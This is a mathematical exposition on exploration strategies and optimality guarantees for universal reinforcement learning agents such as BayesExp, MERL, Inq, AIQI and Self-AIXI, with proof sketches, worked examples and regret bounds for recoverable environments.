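A prior over an infinite class may have infinite entropy. For example, weights proportional to $1/(n (\log n)^2)$ for $n \ge 2$ have a finite sum but infinite entropy. AIXI's weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ also have infinite entropy. Dividing each weight by $K(\nu)^2$ and rescaling makes the entropy finite and only slightly changes the preference for simple environments.

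### The version for countable classes

Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, a thesis from 2013, introduced the first version of BayesExp. As Leike restates it, the agent has a decreasing sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that goes to zero, and at each decision it does one of two things:

1. If some policy has an expected information gain above $\varepsilon_t$ over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, it follows the policy with the highest expected gain for all of those steps.
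2. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy.

The information-seeking policy is the solution to a planning problem under the mixture $\xi$, with information gain in place of reward. Aslanides therefore describes the agent as keeping track of two value functions.

BayesExp decides when to explore using the expected information gain, which depends only on the agent's own posterior. A simpler agent would explore until the mixture was accurate about every policy and then act Bayes-optimally forever. Leike points out that such an agent cannot tell when to switch, because it would have to compare its value with the optimal value in the unknown true environment.

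In the earlier two-action example, where action 1 may start to give reward at some unknown step, BayesExp never permanently stops trying action 1. Suppose the agent last tried it at step 100 and got 0, so that the environments in which action 1 gives reward later have a total weight of 1/103. A Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ never tries again. But by step 400, a single try has an expected information gain of about 0.062 bits. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the threshold has fallen to 0.05, so BayesExp must have started another exploration phase by then. If that phase also finds no reward, the remaining weight shrinks and the next phase comes much later. It still comes eventually, because the expected gain from another try stays above some positive number while the threshold falls toward zero.

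### Why it is weakly optimal, and only weakly

Lattimore's theorem states that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every countable class if $H_t(\varepsilon)$ never decreases with $t$ and

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t\, t} \to 0.$$

This ratio comes from counting the steps the agent spends exploring. Each phase that starts by step $t$ has an expected gain above $\varepsilon_t$. If the prior has finite entropy, the sum of these expected gains over all phases has a finite expectation, so with probability one the sum is a finite number $S$. At most $S/\varepsilon_t$ phases can then start by step $t$, and none lasts longer than $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so together they take at most $S H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ steps, a vanishing share of the agent's time. Leike states the theorem without a condition on the prior, but this count requires finite entropy.

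With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the effective horizon at step $10^6$ is 66 steps, and the agent has explored for at most $66{,}000 \times S$ steps, or $6.6\% \times S$ of its steps so far. By step $10^{12}$ this bound falls to $0.013\% \times S$. The schedule $\varepsilon_t = 1/(t+1)$ works for Thompson sampling but falls too fast here, because $1/\varepsilon_t$ alone exceeds $t$.

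The longer the horizon, the more slowly $\varepsilon_t$ must shrink. Under the discount function $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon grows roughly like $\sqrt{t}$, so $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ shrinks too fast but $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$ works. Leike notes that a suitable schedule exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than $t$. If the horizon grows in proportion to $t$, no schedule works, because BayesExp is deterministic and no deterministic agent is weakly optimal over all computable environments under such discounting.

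When BayesExp is not exploring, its expected information gain is at most $\varepsilon_t$ for every policy, including those it never follows. For example, suppose the true environment has a posterior weight of 0.1 and $\varepsilon_t = 0.001$ bits. The divergence between the true environment and the mixture is then at most 0.01 bits under any policy. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most 0.059, so the mixture's value for any policy is off by at most about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore within about 0.12 of the best. This gap goes to zero as $\varepsilon_t$ does, provided the true environment keeps its weight. The agent's own value may still be lower, because it may be about to start an exploration phase. The proof for finite classes shows how to deal with this.

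BayesExp is not asymptotically optimal in mean over all computable environments. Because it is a deterministic agent, it can produce only one history in a deterministic environment, so its expected gap equals its actual gap. Optimality in mean in all deterministic computable environments would therefore be strong optimality there, which Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem rules out for deterministic agents. Aslanides and colleagues use the words "in mean" when they define BayesExp's guarantee, but their formula is the time-average of weak optimality. Thompson sampling and BayesExp thus have different kinds of guarantees. The later agent Inq also uses information gain, but it chooses at random when to explore, so the theorem does not apply to it.

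### The version for finite classes

In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) wanted to bound the number of bad steps. No agent can have such a bound for a class as large as all computable environments. Their agent, BayesExp, takes a finite class of $K$ environments, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and uses geometric discounting and unnormalised values.

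In place of information gain, this version uses the total variation distance between an environment's predictions and the mixture's over the next $d$ steps, where

$$d = \frac{\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/12)}{\log \gamma}.$$

Each environment starts with a prior weight of $1/K$ and a counter at zero. The agent then repeats these instructions:

1. List the candidate policies, which are the optimal policy for each remaining environment and the Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture.
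2. Find the candidate policy and the remaining environment for which the distance from the mixture is greatest.
3. If this distance exceeds $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/4$, explore. Add to every environment's counter its squared distance from the mixture under the chosen policy, follow that policy for $d$ steps, and then delete all environments whose counters exceed $\log(4K/\delta^2)$.
4. Otherwise follow the Bayes-optimal policy for one step, and add the squared one-step distances to the counters.

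With $K = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent explores if the greatest distance exceeds 0.0025, each exploration phase lasts about 67 steps, and the limit for the counters is $\log 16{,}000 \approx 9.68$.

The proof first shows that the agent probably never deletes the true environment. A Bayesian mixture that gives the true environment a weight of $1/K$ has a limited total prediction error, because each large error tends to raise that weight. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the summed squared distance between the true environment and the mixture exceeds $\log(4K/\delta^2)$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. So in the example, the true environment's counter stays below 9.68 with probability at least 0.975.

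The counters also limit the number of exploration phases. Each phase adds at least $0.0025^2$ to the counter of some remaining environment, and there are ten counters. There can therefore be at most $10 \times 9.68/0.0025^2$ phases, or about 15.5 million, which would take about a billion steps.

Whenever the agent is not exploring, all remaining environments nearly agree with the mixture about every candidate policy. These candidates include both the optimal policy for the true environment and the Bayes-optimal policy, so the mixture is nearly accurate for both. The Bayes-optimal policy's value is therefore at most $7\varepsilon/12$ below the optimal value, or 0.058 in the example.

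But the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy only until the next exploration phase, which may start soon and lose a lot of reward. The agent can therefore be more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal even at a step where it isn't exploring. This happens only when it has a substantial chance of exploring within the next $d$ steps, and if that chance keeps recurring, the agent must eventually explore. Since the number of exploration phases is limited, a concentration inequality also limits the number of such steps. In the example, there are up to 26 billion of them.

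Adding the two counts gives the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimal value on at most

$$\frac{416\, K d}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2} \log \frac{4K}{\delta^2}$$

steps. In the example this is about $2.7 \times 10^{10}$.

### What 27 billion steps means

The bound has to hold for any ten environments, however hard they are to tell apart and whenever their differences appear. The accuracy is also strict, since 0.1 is 1% of the maximum value of 10. If the designer accepts a gap of 1 instead, the bound falls to about 180 million. The factor 416 comes from the proof, and Lattimore and Hutter say that choosing the constants more carefully would reduce it to about 200. About 96% of the bound comes from the steps at which the agent is acting well but may soon explore.

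The agent can do far better in easy classes, because it deletes an environment as soon as the accumulated distance is large enough. Lattimore and Hutter show this for a class of bandits with $\gamma = 0$. In the $k$-th bandit, arm $k$ gives a reward with probability 1/2 and every other arm with probability $1/2 - \Delta_k$. With ten bandits and every $\Delta_k = 0.3$, their bound for this class is about 3,300 bad steps for $\delta = 0.05$, while the general formula gives about 4 million for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

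For the hardest classes, the general bound is nearly the best possible. Lattimore and Hutter state that for some class of $K$ environments every agent has, with probability at least $\delta$, on the order of

$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3} \log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

bad steps. The upper bound is larger by only one factor of $\log(1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)))$, apart from constants. In the example this factor is 4.6.

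The hard class of environments has one action that always gives reward 1/2 and another that gives reward 1 with probability slightly above or below 1/2. The better action changes once, at a different time in each environment. The agent can detect the change only by sampling the second action, because the first always gives the same reward. Ordinary bandits would be too easy, because their reward probabilities never change and an agent has to identify the better arm only once.

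### The earlier algorithm MERL

Sunehag and Hutter took the deletion rule for their optimistic agent from MERL, an agent by Lattimore and colleagues. MERL explores only while some policy's value differs by more than $\varepsilon/4$ between two remaining environments. Otherwise it follows the optimal policy for the first remaining environment on its list. Any remaining environment would do, because each policy has nearly the same value in all of them.

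MERL tests the two environments only on the rewards they predict and ignores all observations. The average error is zero for the true environment. At least one of the two has a predictable error of more than $\varepsilon/8$, but the agent doesn't know which one, and this makes the proof difficult.

Ignoring observations can waste much of the evidence. Suppose a lamp is red in one environment and green in another, and their noisy rewards under some policy have slightly different averages. One look at the lamp would tell the environments apart, but MERL may need on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ phases to do so by reward, or 10,000 in the example. BayesExp compares complete percepts, and each phase updates the counters of all environments instead of two.

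For the same ten environments and the same $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, MERL's explicit bound is about $4 \times 10^{15}$ bad steps, more than 100,000 times the bound for BayesExp. Both numbers are upper limits from proofs, so their ratio does not measure how much faster BayesExp learns in practice.

MERL does have a result for infinite compact classes. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. If $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the class, a modified MERL keeps its totals for balls instead of single environments, and the bound for $N$ environments then applies with an accuracy of $2\varepsilon$. For Markov decision processes, the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of states, although specialised algorithms need a number of steps that is at most quadratic in the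 number of states.

Lattimore and colleagues also warn against treating sample complexity as the only goal. In some classes, an agent could minimise it by entering a trap. MERL does not do this, so its bounds look poor in such classes.

### Exploring options that cannot be best

Sunehag and Hutter say that the designer of the countable-class BayesExp adjusted a Bayesian agent in an irrational way. This extends their charge of irrationality, illustrated by the option in $[0, 0.3]$ and the one in $[0.7, 0.8]$.

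The objection does apply to that version. In the class of four bandits used for Thompson sampling, arm d is never better than arm a. But after the agent has ruled out $\nu_2$, one pull of arm d has an expected information gain of 0.32 bits, compared with 0.17 for arm b and none for arm a. An agent that maximised the information gain from its next step would choose arm d. Over longer phases, BayesExp may try arm b first, but it must eventually test arm d, because only arm d can distinguish $\nu_3$ from the true environment $\mu$.

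However, a rule that excludes options that cannot be best would also exclude options that are useful only for the information they provide, such as an arm that gives no reward but shows which other arm is best. The agent can ignore the poor option in the interval example because trying it gives information only about that option, but in general environments an unrewarding action may be the quickest way to learn about other actions.

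At first sight, the 2014 version avoids the original objection. It follows only policies that are optimal for a remaining environment or for the mixture. If one option returns at most 0.3 and another at least 0.7 in every remaining environment, no remaining environment's optimal policy picks the first for its reward. The mixture's optimal policy may still pick it to learn something, but only if the expected later reward makes up for the reward lost now.

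The agent's weak point is that it keeps an environment until its counter reaches a limit, even if an observation has already refuted it. In the class of four bandits with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this limit is $\log 6{,}400 \approx 8.76$. The first pull of arm c gives 0 and refutes $\nu_2$, in which arm c always gives a reward. But the counter of $\nu_2$ is then only 0.56, and each further phase adds at most 1. Since $\nu_2$ now disagrees with the mixture about arm c as strongly as possible, the agent selects arm c for nine more phases, or about 600 steps without reward. Deleting refuted environments immediately would prevent this without any risk of deleting the true environment, which is never refuted.

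### What Thompson sampling leaves unlearned

In the same class, Thompson sampling never pulls arm d, so it never rules out $\nu_3$. The 2014 version of BayesExp doesn't rule it out either, because none of its candidate policies pulls arm d.

The countable-class version keeps returning to arm d until almost nothing is left to learn from it. Leike points out that BayesExp and Thompson sampling are closely linked. The proof for Leike and colleagues' Thompson-sampling agent uses the average distance between the environments and the mixture under the agent's own policy. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, this distance is the policy's expected information gain. For Thompson sampling, it is enough that the agent has nothing more to learn from following this one policy. BayesExp exploits only when the agent has almost nothing left to learn from any policy, so it also learns what would happen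 under plans that are not optimal in any environment it considers possible. In the four bandits, the agent loses 3/4 of a reward each time it pulls arm d, and what it learns never improves a later choice.

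## Reaching optimality with probability one

Thompson sampling and BayesExp commit to each experiment for an effective horizon, so in some environments their value drops infinitely often. A strongly optimal agent must keep exploring as long as there is something to learn, without committing to long experiments. No deterministic agent can do this in all computable environments, but some randomised agents can.

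### Random bursts

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper, which contains the theorem against deterministic agents, also describes a randomised agent. This agent acts optimally for the first environment that fits the history in a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step $n$, it also has probability $1/n$ of starting a burst of $\log n$ random actions. The bursts never stop, because the series $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ diverges, but on average they take up only about 95 of the first million steps. Under geometric discounting, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability one.

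The agent needs bursts of random actions because a better plan may pay off only after several steps. If it decided separately at each step whether to act at random, the chance of two random actions in a row would be about $1/n^2$. These chances have a finite sum, so the agent would take two random actions in a row only finitely often. With two actions to choose from, a burst of at least $h$ steps matches any given $h$-step plan with probability $2^{-h}$, so one of the bursts eventually matches it.

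The bursts also prevent strong optimality. At the start of each burst, the agent is about to act at random for longer than its effective horizon, so in many environments its value is well below the optimum.

### Inq

Cohen and colleagues call their agent the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Like BayesExp, it explores to gain information, but it decides at every step whether to keep exploring.

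An $m$-step expedition is the policy with the highest expected information gain over $m$ steps. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, both the one that starts now and those that started $k = 1, \dots, m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of the $m$-step expedition that started $k$ steps ago with probability

$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V_{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\}.$$

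Here $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain, calculated at its start, and $\eta$ is a positive constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. For each $m$ there are at most $m$ values of $k$, so the expeditions of length $m$ have a total probability of at most $1/(m(m+1))$. These bounds add up to 1 over all $m$.

To complete an $m$-step expedition through its exploratory draws, Inq has to choose it $m$ times in a row. For a ten-step expedition, the probability of choosing it is at most 1/1,100 each time, so the probability of choosing it all ten times is at most about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Cohen and colleagues accept this extreme inefficiency because locking an agent into long expeditions would make its value fall repeatedly. In the example where Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, Inq can turn back after the first step of the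 unrewarding path, and in the long run it nearly always does.

### Why Inq is strongly optimal

The proof first shows that Inq's exploration probability goes to zero. Fix a length $m$ and consider expeditions that start $m$ steps apart, so that they don't overlap. Inq completes each one with probability at least $\rho^m$, where $\rho = \rho_{m,0}$ at its start, and the expected gain from completing it is at least $\rho/\eta$. On average, Inq therefore gains at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ from each. But the total expected gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior. Adding up the $m$ possible starting points, and dividing by $w(\mu)$ to pass from the mixture to the true environment, gives

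$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t \rho_{m,0}(h_{<t})^{m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\, \eta\, \mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

If the prior has finite entropy, the sum is finite with probability one, so $\rho_{m,0}$ goes to zero. For the four equally likely bandits used earlier, the entropy is 2 bits and $w(\mu) = 1/4$. With $\eta = 1$ and $m = 1$, the bound is 8, so the probability of a one-step expedition exceeds 0.1 on at most 800 steps on average. For ten-step expeditions, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about $5 \times 10^{38}$ on the average number of steps where the probability of an expedition exceeds 1/2,200.

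This argument treats each expedition length separately, but the total exploration probability also goes to zero. Expeditions of 1,000 steps or more never have a total probability above 1/1,000, and the probability of each of the finitely many shorter lengths goes to zero. The same reasoning works with any other cutoff.

Cohen and colleagues write that any prior with positive weight on every environment is enough, but this part of their proof requires the prior to have finite entropy. Their own prior does, because its weights are proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ instead of AIXI's $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

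The second part of the proof shows that the mixture learns to predict the results of every policy. For a fixed $m$, the limit $1/(m^2(m+1))$ stays the same, so $\rho_{m,0}$ can go to zero only if the expected information gain does. This is the highest gain available from any $m$-step policy. Since it is a posterior-weighted average of divergences, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}_m(\mu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t}) \le \frac{V_{\mathrm{IG}}}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})}.$$

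The posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number with probability one, so the right side goes to zero.

Finally, we choose $m$ so that only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight lies more than $m$ steps ahead. Once the mixture is accurate enough over $m$ steps, its Bayes-optimal policy is within $4\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the true environment. Inq is increasingly likely to follow this policy for the next $m$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $m$ is 44. If the chance of exploring is below 0.0001 at each of these steps, Inq's gap is less than 0.045. By waiting long enough, we can make both $\varepsilon$ and the chance of exploring arbitrarily small, so the gap goes to zero with probability one.

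### The bounded horizon

The last step uses the same $m$ at all times, so the effective horizon must be bounded over time for each $\varepsilon$. Geometric discounting satisfies this. If the horizon keeps growing, the agent needs accurate predictions over ever longer periods, which accuracy over each fixed period does not guarantee. For example, an error of $k/(k+t)$ in predictions $k$ steps ahead goes to zero as $t$ grows for every fixed $k$, but it is 1/2 whenever $k = t$.

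Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still lists the question as open.

Inq is not computable over this class. Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, even a randomised one, is strongly optimal in all computable environments. With two actions, an environment can compute the probability that the agent takes each one and reward only the less likely action. The agent then gets at most about half of the available reward, so it isn't weakly optimal either.

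### AIQI: random actions at a constant rate

Inq has to compare expeditions of every length. Kim and Lee's agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), explores by a much simpler rule, taking a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$. AIQI is also the first model-free universal agent with an optimality proof. It uses a Bayesian mixture to predict its own future reward and has no model of its environment.

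For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest expected rounded reward, and otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. Each prediction is for taking the action now and behaving as usual afterwards, and AIQI does not plan or simulate what might happen.

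The agent learns the result of an action only $H$ steps later, so the latest results are always missing. AIQI therefore cycles through $N \ge H$ separate predictors. With $N = 104$, the predictor for step 1,000 learns from the results of steps 896, 792 and so on, which are all complete.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a suitable choice of parameters keeps the gap at or below $\varepsilon$ in the limit, with probability one. With $c = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$, the parameters are suitable if $\tau \le c$, $1/M \le c$, $H$ is the effective horizon for $c$, and $N \ge H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can act at random once in 1,000 steps, with $M = 1{,}000$, $H = 66$ and $N = 104$. Each predictor's class must also contain the correct predictor for the agent's own results. This condition is demanding because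 those results depend on the predictors themselves. The theorem extends to discount functions that fall at least as fast as a geometric one, since these also have a bounded horizon.

By the merging theorem, AIQI learns to predict the results of its own policy. This policy gives every action a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, so it follows any $l$-step plan with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^l$. The prediction error along such a plan is therefore at most about $(|\mathcal{A}|/\tau)^l$ times the error under the agent's own policy. In the example with two actions, the proof looks 39 steps ahead, so this factor reaches $5 \times 10^{128}$. But the factor is constant and the error under the agent's own policy goes to zero, so the error along the plan also goes to zero.

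The proof then has to show that choosing well one action at a time is enough. Let $\delta_t$ be the most the agent could gain by choosing its next action differently and then behaving as usual. The gap to the optimal value satisfies

$$\Delta_t \le \delta_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1}],$$

where the expectation is over what follows a suitably chosen action. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that if $\delta$ stays below some number at all the histories involved, the gap is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that number, plus a small remainder for steps beyond the lookahead.

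### Why a gap remains

Even with perfect predictions, the random actions can raise $\delta_t$ by as much as $2\tau$, and so raise the bound on the gap by as much as $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.02 in the example. Rounding and the limit of $H$ steps add 0.04, and the steps beyond the 39-step lookahead add 0.02. The remaining 0.02 is for prediction errors. The actual gap may be much smaller, but as long as $\tau$ is fixed, it can't go to zero in an environment where random actions reduce reward.

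Kim and Lee note that Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can match this guarantee for $\varepsilon < 1/4$ in all computable environments.

AIQI's guarantee covers only histories it produces itself. Suppose a task pays 1 if the agent takes action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 but later deviates, and 0.3 if it starts with any other action. If AIQI learns from the history of a policy that completes the full sequence only 15% of the time, it estimates that starting with action 1 is worth 0.15 and picks another action. AIXI can avoid this mistake because it uses a model of the task to work out what a better policy would earn.

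### Repairing Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a model of its environment but does not plan. It predicts its own later actions with a mixture of policies and takes the action with the highest value under that mixture and its environment model. Kim and Lee, citing Cole Wyeth, object that the original proof of optimality relies on unjustified assumptions.

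They fix this by adding random actions at a constant rate $\tau$. The combined mixture then learns to predict the results of the agent's own policy, provided that the true environment and this policy are in their respective classes. The rest of the proof is almost the same as for AIQI. Self-AIXI does not round its predictions or cut them off after $H$ steps, so only the random actions cause a permanent gap, which is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$.

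### Why the rate can't simply fall to zero

Taking random actions less and less often may not close AIQI's gap. Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent that explores at rate $1/t$ may miss features of an environment that are visible only once every $2^t$ steps.

For example, suppose that action 0 always gives 1/2. Action 1 gives 0, except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives 1 and unlocks a reward of 1 for every later use. An agent that prefers action 0 and acts at random with probability $1/t$ tries action 1 at step $2^k$ with probability $1/2^{k+1}$. If it hasn't found the reward by step 1,000, the chance that it ever will is about one in a thousand. If it never does, its gap returns to about 1/2 at every power of two, so it is not strongly optimal. Reducing the exploration rate more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because for any computable rate that goes to zero, there is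 an environment with opportunities only at steps where the rate has fallen below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

The agent with random bursts can miss this reward too. It is still weakly optimal, because under geometric discounting the gap between its value and the optimal value is large only shortly before each opportunity, and these periods make up a vanishing share of all steps.

AIQI avoids the problem because its exploration rate never falls. With $\tau = 0.001$, it has at least a 1/2,000 chance of finding the reward at every opportunity, so it eventually finds it with probability one. On average this could take 2,000 opportunities, and the 2,000th comes at step $2^{2000}$. Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't conflict with the warning, which is about rates that go to zero. In their proof, such a rate would make the factor $(|\mathcal{A}|/\tau)^l$ grow without limit, and the merging theorem does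 not establish whether the prediction error shrinks fast enough to make up for it.

Inq's exploration probability goes to zero, but it depends on what is left to learn, not on the step number. Suppose Inq gives this environment a weight of 1/100 and the rest to one in which action 1 never gives a reward. One try at an opportunity has an expected information gain of 0.08 bits. With $\eta = 1$, Inq tries action 1 with a probability of at least 8% at every opportunity until its first try, which takes at most about 12 opportunities on average. Kim and Lee suggest studying AIQI with this kind of information-seeking exploration.

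### The agents compared

A rate in the table is a proved bound on the number of bad steps, meaning steps where the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimal value.

| Agent | Class of environments | Kind of optimality | Condition on the horizon | Rate known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent | Classes that meet the self-optimizing condition | Strong; not even weak over all computable environments | Depends on the class | No |
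| Thompson sampling | Countable | In mean, though the proof has a weak point inside blocks; not strong | None | No |
| Optimism, deterministic | Finite | Strong; exactly optimal after some step | Geometric discounting | Yes |
| Optimism, stochastic | Finite | Gap goes to zero with high probability | Geometric discounting | Only for $\gamma = 0$, with MERL's deletion rule |
| Optimism, adding environments gradually | Countable, deterministic | Weak | Geometric discounting | Only up to an unknown constant |
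| MERL | Finite or compact | Limited number of bad steps, with high probability | Geometric discounting | Yes |
| BayesExp, 2013 version | Countable, finite-entropy prior | Weak | Grows more slowly than the agent's age | No |
| BayesExp, 2014 version | Finite | Limited number of bad steps, with high probability | Geometric discounting | Yes |
| Random bursts | All deterministic computable environments | Weak | Geometric discounting | No |
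| Inq | Countable, finite-entropy prior | Strong | Bounded | No |
| AIQI | Classes for which its predictors include the correct one | Strong, up to $\varepsilon$ | Bounded; discount falls at least geometrically | No |
| Self-AIXI with random actions | Countable, with its own policy in the policy class | Strong, up to $\varepsilon$ | Geometric discounting | No |

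## Regret bounds when mistakes can be repaired

Unlike the gap to the optimal value, regret counts what the agent has already lost. For a policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, the regret after $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big].$$

Every reward counts equally, however late it comes. The comparison policy $\pi'$ is chosen with knowledge of $\mu$ and may differ for each $m$. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ goes to zero, so that the agent's average reward per step approaches the best possible average.

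### Heaven and hell

No agent has sublinear regret in every computable environment. Hutter's example uses two environments. In one, taking action $\alpha$ first leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) and taking $\beta$ first leads to hell (reward 0 forever), and in the other the two actions are swapped. An agent that starts with $\alpha$ with probability $p$ has regret $(1-p)m$ over $m$ steps in one environment and $pm$ in the other, and at least one of these is $m/2$ or more. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives the same example as a Markov decision process with three states. Even an agent that knows everything about the process except which action is good can't guarantee sublinear regret.

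### Recoverability

To get a positive result, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment lets the agent repair its mistakes. They call an environment $\nu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big] \Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The definition of recoverability compares two agents at step $t$. One has followed the optimal policy from the start, and the other has followed some policy $\pi$. From step $t$ on, both act optimally. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values goes to zero as $t$ grows, however bad $\pi$ was, while in the heaven-and-hell environments it stays at 1.

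Theories of Markov decision processes usually make assumptions about which states the agent can reach instead. In an ergodic process, as Osband and Van Roy define it, the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. In a communicating process, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A weakly communicating process may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. Ergodicity is the strongest of these assumptions, because it means that even an agent that tries to avoid a state ends up there again.

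Recoverability compares only the values of agents that have switched to the optimal policy, so it makes sense even if no state ever recurs. The environment that rewards an agent for correctly saying "prime" or "composite" at each step is recoverable because earlier answers don't affect later rewards, although no finite set of states can describe it.

### How the discount function changes what is recoverable

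Suppose an agent can work in either of two rooms. Room A gives a reward of 1 per step and room B gives 0.4. The agent can step from A to B at any time, but returning takes ten steps without reward. This process is communicating, so no mistake is permanent.

Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, going from B to A is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ and staying in B is worth 0.4. An agent in B therefore stays there, even if it knows everything about both rooms. Its value is 0.6 lower than in A at every time step, so the environment is not recoverable.

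With the discount function $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the remaining weight is $\Gamma_t \approx 2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. The ten-step walk uses up 39% of the remaining weight at step 100, 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. The value lost by being in the wrong room goes to zero, so the environment is recoverable. Leike and colleagues note that every weakly communicating process with finitely many states, even a partially observable one, is recoverable as long as the effective horizon grows without bound.

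If the horizon stays the same length, the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery. The two rooms don't, so they are not recoverable under geometric discounting. Leike and colleagues say the same of weakly communicating processes in general, but bandits are an exception. They are recoverable under any discounting because no pull affects later ones.

The two-room example also shows that even the discounted-optimal policy can have linear regret. If the agent starts in B and $\gamma = 0.9$, this policy stays there and earns $0.4m$. The best policy for a long run of $m$ steps walks to A immediately and earns $m - 10$, so the regret is $0.6m - 10$. None of this loss comes from learning, since the discounted-optimal policy is computed from the true environment. Under $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the optimal policy stays in B for 35 steps and then walks to A, and its regret levels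 off at 21.

### The sublinear-regret theorem

Leike and colleagues prove that a policy has sublinear regret in $\mu$ if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there, $\mu$ is recoverable, and the discount function meets three conditions:

- Every weight $\gamma_t$ is positive.
- The weights never increase with $t$.
- For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $t$.

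Geometric discounting meets these conditions, and so does the discount function $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon of this second function is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step 1,000,000, so it falls from 9.4% of the steps elapsed to 0.9%.

For the proof, let $\pi_m$ be a policy that earns the most in the first $m$ steps, and let $d_k$ be its expected reward at step $k$ minus the agent's. The regret is then $d_1 + \dots + d_m$. The proof compares the two policies' discounted values at a late step $t$:

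1. By recoverability, the optimal value available to the agent has nearly the same expectation as the optimal value available to $\pi_m$, because both are close to what the optimal policy would have available.
2. By optimality in mean, the agent's own expected value is close to the optimal value available to it.
3. The value of $\pi_m$ is at most the optimal value available to it.

The agent's expected value is therefore less than $\varepsilon$ below that of $\pi_m$ at every step from some $t_0$ on. Recoverability covers all policies at once, so the same $t_0$ works for every $m$. Written in terms of rewards, this is

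$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k d_k < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

A lemma turns these discounted averages into an ordinary sum. If the differences $d_k$ lie between $-1$ and 1 and satisfy the last inequality, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_k \;\le\; \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\, H_m(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\,t_0 + \varepsilon(m+1).$$

For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 1{,}000$, the regret after a million steps is at most about 11,000. As $m$ grows, $t_0/m$ and $H_m(\varepsilon)/m$ go to zero, so the average regret per step falls to $\varepsilon$ or below. This holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so the regret is sublinear.

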